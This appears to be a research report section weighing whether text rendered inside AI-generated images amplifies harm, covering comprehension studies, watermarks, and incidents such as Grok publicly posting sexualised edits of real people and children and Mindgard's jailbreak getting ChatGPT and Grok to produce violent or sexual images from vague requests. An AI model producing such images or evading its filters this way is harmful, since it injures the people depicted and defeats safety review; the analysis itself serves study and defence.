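A page of type contains the same words in an image as in a chat, so if the image is easier to follow, the reason must be its layout, its drawings or its shorter length. Much of the research cited in favour of "visual" information tests the effect of adding drawings to text, not of putting the text in an image.

Adding drawings does help on average. Erin McTigue of the University of Stavanger and her colleagues combined 39 experiments published between 1985 and 2018 and found that graphics improved students' reading comprehension by a Hedges's g of 0.39. This measure is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups:

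g = (mean with graphics − mean without) / pooled standard deviation

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.39 means the average student with graphics did better than about 65% of students without them, compared with 50% if graphics made no difference. The type of graphic did not significantly affect the result.

*Using pictures to convey health information* (2020) reviewed 54 randomised trials with patients and consumers and pooled the results of 42. Pictures moderately improved understanding and recall, though results varied substantially between trials. The review also suggests that icons with few words may work best, which doesn't describe a page full of instructions.

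The results are weaker when researchers compare a complete infographic with well-written plain text. *No difference in knowledge obtained from infographic or plain language summary* (Buljan, Malicki and colleagues, 2018) reports three randomised trials with 171 students, 99 consumers and 64 doctors. Participants read about a medical review from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises evidence on treatments. All three groups liked the infographic better, by about half a standard deviation, but learned no more from it than from the plain summary.

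*How to present economic evaluations to non-technical audiences* reports a similar trial with 324 members of the public. Of the people given an infographic, 73% answered all three comprehension questions correctly, compared with 69% of those given plain text and 54% of those given a video. The four-point gap between infographic and text could easily be due to chance in groups of about 115 people.

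A smaller study, *Trial of infographics in Northern Ireland (TINI)* (McCrorie, Chen and colleagues, 2018), gave 30 men over 50 either a text or one of two infographics about age and cancer risk. The men given an infographic were more likely to know how the two are related. The trial had only about ten men in each group and a single fact to learn, so it is weak evidence of how people would follow a long procedure.

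If text in an image is easier to follow, the reason may be its brevity rather than the format. *Comparison of blogshots with plain language summaries of Cochrane systematic reviews* (Buljan, Tokalić and colleagues, 2020) tested "blogshots", simple social media graphics with no more than three bullet points, against text that could run to nearly 500 words. Among 238 patients and students, those with blogshots scored 7.01 out of 8 on comprehension and those with the longer text scored 6.46.

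The participants had the summary in front of them while they answered, and it is easier to find a fact in three bullet points than in four paragraphs. A typed message with three points might have worked just as well. The difference was also barely statistically significant, and was not significant when the researchers analysed patients and students as separate groups in the same model.

Some of the strongest results for visual material come from video. *The effectiveness of visual-based interventions on health literacy in health care* (Galmarini, Marciano and Schulz, 2024) reviewed 28 studies, 20 of which used video alone. Comprehension was better with videos than with written material (g = 0.65). There were too few studies of charts, booklets and other formats to pool, and only one of the four booklet studies showed a clear advantage. Even the finding for video depends on the material, since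 video did poorly in the economics trial.

### Readers with low literacy

Pictures might matter most to people who struggle with text. Based on 13 trials, *Using pictures to convey health information* found a large improvement in understanding among people with lower health literacy (a limited ability to find and use health information). *Low literacy and written drug information* concludes that images and short, structured text can help people with low literacy start reading a leaflet and stay interested in it.

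A chatbot's long answer may put off someone who reads poorly, while an illustrated page could help that person follow instructions they would otherwise have abandoned. This is a serious point in favour of Xie and colleagues' argument. There are many such readers. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* cites an estimate that 46% of Europeans have limited health literacy.

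But the pictures have to be good. In the same review of drug labels, icons helped these readers in one study, but in others the readers often misunderstood them. In *Pharmaceutical indication pictograms for low literacy viewers*, 85 of 90 people understood a pictogram for diarrhoea, but only 49 understood the one for dizziness, including just 10 of the 28 people with the lowest health literacy. *Symbolated texts as an assistive technology* found that people understood a text less well when it had picture symbols added to the words, a common aid for readers with intellectual disabilities.

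Even short written instructions can be hard to understand. Hwang, Tram and Knarr (2005), in *The effect of illustrations on patient comprehension of medication instruction labels*, asked 130 patients in Toronto to explain five labels from pill bottles. Everyone understood three of the labels completely, with or without illustrations, so pictures could not have improved comprehension of those. For the two most complex labels, patients explained the text-only version completely correctly only 34% to 55% of the time. If many patients misread a label of a few words, more of them would probably misunderstand a full page of unfamiliar steps.

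### Following instructions by hand

Most of these studies asked people questions about what they had read. Pictures may help more when people have to follow a procedure. *IBES*, a paper about a tool that turns videos into instructions, cites research in which combining words and pictures helped especially with procedural tasks. The usual explanation is that people process words and pictures partly separately, so using both strains memory less.

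In an assembly experiment with 120 undergraduates, described in *comprehension spatial and contextual information pictures and text*, the effect of pictures depended on what they conveyed. The researchers moved different kinds of information between words and pictures and measured the students' speed and accuracy. Students worked far faster when spatial information was in pictures, but they made fewer errors when it was in words. Pictures that showed the context of a step made them much faster and slightly more accurate.

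Someone assembling a bookcase benefits from speed and loses only a few minutes to a mistake. In a dangerous procedure, a single mistake can make the whole attempt fail, so the version that leads to fewer mistakes could be more harmful, even if it takes longer to follow.

Putting two of these results into the formula gives a rough sense of scale. Visual abstracts got 2.1 times as many views as citation-only posts, and 1.06 times as many people answered everything correctly with an infographic as with plain text, which multiplies to about 2.2. If nothing else differed, a poster would lead to more harm than typed text as long as its chance of being correct was more than about 45% of the text's (1 ÷ 2.2), so drawing errors would have to be quite common to cancel out the gain. The two figures come from kidney research and health economics, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that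 the format is more likely to double the harm than to multiply it by a hundred.

### From understanding to acting

*Explaining juvenile idiopathic arthritis to paediatric patients using illustrations and easy-to-read texts* discusses a review of 54 trials, which found that pictures improved understanding but did not make patients follow their treatment more closely overall. Some patients with low literacy did get better at taking the right dose.

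Other studies are more favourable. *From image to insight* describes a randomised study of patients with stitched wounds, in which those given cartoon instructions were more likely to read them, answer questions correctly and carry out the daily care. Those patients already wanted their wounds to heal, so the cartoons only had to help them do it. A clear poster might similarly help someone who has already decided to commit a crime, but it is much less likely to make anyone want to commit one.

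Presentation can affect what readers believe, however. In the 2020 trial by Buljan and colleagues, patients rated the same treatment as more effective when they read about it on a blogshot (13.6 out of 20) than in the longer summary (11.8). Medical students rated it as less effective on the blogshot (11.2) than in the summary (13.0). A professional-looking page might therefore give some readers too much confidence in instructions that don't work, which could lead to more attempts and injuries without more successful crimes.

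Reach matters most for self-harm instructions, because the reader is also the victim, and someone in distress may see the picture in a feed without searching for it. The earlier example, in which 100,000 accidental viewers added almost nothing to the expected harm, would badly underestimate the harm here, because some of those viewers could already be at risk.

### Searching, copying and correcting

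Text in an image is harder to search for than typed text. A search engine can find a typed page by any phrase on it, but it can find an image that way only if it has recognized the text or someone has described it. This matters because people may need instructions long after they were posted. Hoffberg and colleagues cite an estimate that the average tweet has a half-life of 24 minutes, so an image that is popular in a feed may be hard to find by the next week.

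Typed instructions are also easier to correct and translate than instructions in an image. If a forum post contains a wrong quantity, another user can copy the text and post a corrected version, while a mistake in a poster stays in every copy that people forward. Readers who don't know the language can paste typed text into a translator, but translating a picture takes an extra step.

Vision-language models have made it much easier to extract text from images. GPT-4o transcribed the posters in Ying and colleagues' study, and a reader could use a similar model to copy, translate or explain one. An image generator can also edit a picture, including its words. A commercial chatbot may refuse to help with a harmful page, but ordinary OCR software and open models on a home computer may not. These tools remove most of the drawbacks of text in images, but they also make the original format less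 important, because anyone can turn typed instructions into a poster or a poster back into text.

### Watermarks and provenance data

An image can hold information about its origin that a copied paragraph usually can't. OpenAI attaches metadata to its images using C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. It also adds an invisible watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID, to images from ChatGPT, its coding product Codex and its API.

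A screenshot creates a new file, so it loses the metadata stored alongside the original picture. The watermark is more likely to survive because it is in the picture itself. In its system card for Images 2.5, OpenAI describes the combination of the two as more resilient but gives no survival rates for screenshots, cropping or repeated compression. It also acknowledges that "there is no single solution to provenance".

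A watermark that survives would help most against forgeries. If a false evacuation order has a watermark from an image generator, a platform or journalist has good reason to doubt it. Harmful instructions work equally well with or without a watermark, and nearly all watermarked images are harmless, so a watermark alone is no reason to remove an image. A developer could still use it to learn that a harmful poster came from its own product and got past its filters.

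Anyone can remove the mark from written instructions by typing them out, which keeps all the harmful content but none of the image. This doesn't work for a fake photograph, because its harm is in the picture.

### When spreading is itself the harm

Depictions spread too, and the argument about reach applies to some of them more directly than to instructions. For a sexual image of a real person made without consent, a crude formula is

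harm = h₀ + h × N

where h₀ is the harm done by making the image, h is the added harm from each viewer and N is the number of viewers. Doubling the audience doubles the second term, whereas doubling the audience of an incorrect set of instructions leaves the number of successful crimes at zero.

The formula unrealistically treats all viewers alike, since one employer or classmate may matter more to the person shown than a thousand strangers. The marketing results on faces suggest that pictures of people may also attract more attention than pages of text, at least on Twitter.

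The UK's deadline for removing non-consensual intimate images is 48 hours after a valid report. If a post's half-life is 24 minutes, that is 120 half-lives, so most of its first audience would have seen it long before the deadline. Removal can still stop later viewers from finding the post, but it can't delete copies people have already saved.

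## What people have done with deployed generators

In the winter of 2025 to 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. This is one of the best-documented misuses of an image generator. The harm came from what the pictures showed, and most of the people who requested them probably didn't need a jailbreak.

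### Counting the Grok images

xAI had added the necessary features over several months. Canada's privacy regulator gives the timeline in its findings, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). (PIPEDA is the country's privacy law for businesses.) Grok's own account on X began making images on request in March 2025 and editing them about a month later. A new model in July kept faces more recognisable in edited pictures. Just before Christmas, xAI added a button that let people open other users' pictures for editing on Grok's website. Pictures made on the website or in the app stayed private unless the user shared them, but the X account replied in the public thread.

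Requests to Grok to undress women and children surged in late December. Interest jumped on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between then and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

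The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, each estimated how many of the images were sexual.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| Dates of those images | January 1–7 | December 29 – January 8 |
| People counted | Women | Men, women and children |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
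| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The newspaper used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to identify which of those pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The nonprofit also used AI in its analysis. It counted 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and scaled that up to a total of 4.6 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

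With a random sample of 20,000, chance could move the 65% by less than a point either way. The definition of "sexualised" matters far more, because the nonprofit counted anyone in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear. Musk's joke about himself would therefore count. Neither group's published method, as Conger and colleagues describe it, includes a step for separating real people from invented ones or checking consent. The totals are good evidence of the scale of sexualised output, but they don't show how many people were victims.

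The nonprofit also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which presents the estimate as a minimum. Vergnolle also treats every image as abuse material, although the nonprofit's definition could include pictures that may not meet the legal definition.

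A third group, AI Forensics, examined more than 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December and found people in minimal clothing in over half of them. By January 13–14, after X had begun to restrict the tool, the share had fallen to close to 10%. The Canadian regulator cites all these figures but takes no position on the exact number of illegal or non-consensual images.

Nobody has a comparable count for the private side of the service. xAI told the regulator that it had no reliable way to estimate how many harmful deepfakes its app and website had produced.

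### Plain requests and weak safeguards

Many users simply asked Grok to remove someone's clothes or put them in a bikini. xAI's policy already banned sexualising children and depicting a person's likeness "in a pornographic manner", but a bikini picture of an adult isn't clearly pornographic. X did not announce until mid-January that its Grok account would no longer produce "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Before then, there may have been no rule against some of these pictures for a jailbreak to get around.

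X and xAI gave the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada a different explanation, that "adversarial users" had deliberately circumvented the safeguards with innocent-sounding words. Some users surely did. xAI said its filters included classifiers that checked for specific keywords, which people can avoid. But a few determined attackers are unlikely to have produced millions of sexualised images in nine days, and the Office concluded that the safeguards had been insufficient.

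The companies' risk assessments help explain why. xAI had recognised that someone could use Grok to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It planned for occasional bad actors and hoped to discourage them by limiting how much people could do without logging in. It rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a low risk, but did not consider what would happen if large numbers of ordinary users made them. It also did not separately assess the X account, even though the account published its pictures automatically.

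That automatic publishing also matters to how harmful images spread. With most generators, a user has to save the picture and find an audience for it. Grok's account posted the edited picture in a conversation that already had an audience, often under the original photograph. Conger and colleagues compare the episode with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos and still images aren't equivalent, but users had to seek out the forum, whereas on X the person in the picture could find it in their own replies.

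### The response to Grok

The two companies began investigating on December 28. On January 8, they limited image generation through the X account to paying subscribers and introduced measures against sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. xAI says it extended those measures to the app and website on January 14. Conger and colleagues reported on January 22 that the app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. Both accounts could be true, since a block on sexual images of real people would still allow sexual images of invented people.

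By March, X had told the Canadian regulator that its changes had cut Grok's "unwanted sexual content violations" by about half. It did not give the original number, so the remaining number could still be large. X had also removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users. That figure covers only one country, but it suggests that a count of user reports may be a poor measure of the size of a problem.

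In June, the regulator found that the companies had broken Canadian privacy law by failing to obtain consent from the people in the pictures and by using their personal information for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. The companies argued that users were primarily responsible for what they generated. They agreed to annual independent audits but refused to suspend the image model while they proved that their safeguards worked. In a news release, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada called for the power to fine companies and order them to comply.

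British and European regulators have taken longer. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation in January and by October was deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). If Ofcom finds a breach, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final one. The same article cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images of people after users said the subjects did not consent.

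The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished on December 3, 2026, when Vergnolle published her commentary. EU law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services. X had filed three annual reports without mentioning Grok as a risk, and in one of them it classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect that week. Vergnolle questions whether new rules will achieve much if regulators don't enforce the existing ones.

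### Child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation counts only material that its analysts have assessed as illegal, a stricter standard than the one behind the 23,000 estimate for Grok. It assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (bdnews24.com, 2026). The total for all of 2025 was 4,512, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The average monthly rate was therefore about 2.8 times that of 2025.

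The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 AI images and videos of child sexual abuse for 2025, 14% more than the year before. Of these, 3,443 were videos, according to *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026). The foundation placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other videos.

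Children themselves are also reporting more fakes. In the first half of 2026, a British service that helps children remove sexual images of themselves received 420 reports of images the children believed were fake. The total for all of 2025 was 397, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may come from ordinary photo editing rather than AI.

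These are counts of what the foundation found and what children reported, so they also depend on how hard analysts look and how many people know where to report. They don't show how offenders made the images. Someone running an open model at home doesn't need a jailbreak, and the foundation's campaign concerns "uncensored" AI systems. A rise in its figures is therefore evidence of growing misuse of image generation, but not necessarily of more successful attacks on commercial safeguards.

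### Violent pictures that nobody described

In June 2026 Mindgard, a British AI security company, showed that ChatGPT could produce prohibited pictures without the user describing them. Its researchers had slightly changed a popular request that people were using for fun. The BBC reported the finding and reviewed some of the images. The images included sexual violence and gruesome crime scenes, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026).

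IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images* reports that Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, was most concerned that the request did not specify the kind of content. When a prompt disguises a violent scene, a filter can look for the violence behind the disguise. This request contained little for a prompt filter to detect, so the image filter had to recognise the problem in the finished picture, and it evidently missed some very graphic ones.

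OpenAI told the BBC that it had investigated the trend and "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The researchers replied that small changes to the request still worked, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). This suggests OpenAI had blocked some versions of the request without fixing the underlying weakness. Mindgard had reported the problem to OpenAI in May. It had apparently received no answer when it published its own account on June 22, although OpenAI had responded to the BBC by then. The security company Malwarebytes covered that account but did not link to it because of the images.

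In July Mindgard found that the jailbreak that affected OpenAI also worked on Grok, which produced images of nude women and bloody body parts with little or no instruction (Axios, *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026). Gangwar (2026), a journalist at the technology site Android Authority, had already obtained disturbing pictures from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with a request that described no scene. He withheld one of Gemini's pictures because it "seemed to border on the illegal".

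These reports show that the failure was possible, but not how often it happened, so they can't be compared with the success rates in *RISE*, where researchers made thousands of attempts and counted the unsuccessful ones too. But even a rare failure would affect many people at OpenAI's scale. If one in a million of its 4 billion weekly images were this bad, that would be 4,000 a week.

Whether this counts as a jailbreak depends on the user. Mindgard altered the request to test the safeguards, so its version counts. Someone who copied the original joke and got a picture of a corpse was not attacking anything, and was the person most likely to be harmed by the picture.

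### Scam advertisements and forged documents

Some scam advertisements combine a false picture with false words. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from them. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes advertisements in which AI-generated or manipulated content impersonates public figures and messages falsely suggest that these figures have profited from an investment. People who click usually reach a fraudulent page, which may ask for their payment details.

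The Commission says that millions of scam advertisements received billions of impressions in the EU, but those totals include scams that didn't use AI. They also don't show whether anyone had to jailbreak a generator. A scammer can generate the celebrity's face and type the investment claim into the advertisement's text box, so the generator writes none of the text. Someone making a propaganda poster or fake notice can likewise add the words to a generated background with ordinary design software.

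Forged receipts and identity papers depend more heavily on a generator's ability to write text. A forger may not need a jailbreak to make a receipt, so attack success rates are a poor guide to how much forgery to expect. A request for a restaurant bill with four dishes and last Tuesday's date looks the same whether the user is making a prop for a play or cheating an employer. A developer can refuse to generate realistic passports without inconveniencing many people, but banning receipts would block plenty of innocent design work.

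They are also a poor guide to how much has already happened. An accountant may discover that a receipt is false by calling the restaurant, but never learn whether the employee used ChatGPT, Photoshop or a real receipt with one digit changed. A watermark would identify the generator if it survived and somebody checked for it, but the employee may have destroyed it by printing and scanning the page.

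### Why harmful instructions would be harder to find

The investigations of Grok, ChatGPT and Meta's advertisements concerned sexual images, violent images and fraud. They do not establish whether anyone outside a research project has made an image containing written instructions and used it to do harm.

The Grok images became a scandal within days because their victims could see them. One woman whose picture Grok had altered replied, "Immediately delete this". Nobody has the same reason to complain about a page of instructions that someone keeps on a phone or shares in a private group.

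Different people hold the pieces of evidence that a convincing case would need. The developer could tell from its logs that its generator made the picture, and whether the generator composed the instructions or copied them from the request. Police who seized a suspect's phone could find the picture and perhaps establish that the suspect followed the instructions. Researchers who monitor extremist groups could see the picture circulating without knowing who made it or how. A court might record it only as a "manual", since the crime is usually the same whatever software produced the page.

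For these reasons, finding no such case in threat reports, court records and the archives of extremist material would be only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose *n* people have made such images for real use, and each case has an independent chance *d* of becoming public and being recognised for what it is. The chance that no case comes to light is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If *d* is 1%, the chance that every case stays hidden is 37% for 100 cases and 5% for 300. If *d* is 20%, the chance is about 1% for only 20 cases. An empty record would therefore be strong evidence against widespread, conspicuous use, but much weaker evidence against a few hundred private images.

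It would also be more informative about serious attacks than about the images. After a bombing, investigators search the suspect's devices and look for the source of the method, so *d* should be much higher for an attack than for a picture someone made but never used. They might still not recognise the source or be able to show that the suspect used it.

Offenders share written instructions, as the 2023 guide to making AI abuse images showed. The claim about amplification depends on whether they would prefer a guide drawn by an image generator, and the spread of the 2023 guide doesn't show that they would.

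Developers are best placed to find out how often people use image generators to produce harmful written instructions. When OpenAI suspends accounts for biological misuse, it could extract the words from the images those accounts generated, have specialists read any that contain instructions, and publish the number of such images without their contents. It could do the same with a random sample of other accounts to estimate how many cases its normal review misses.
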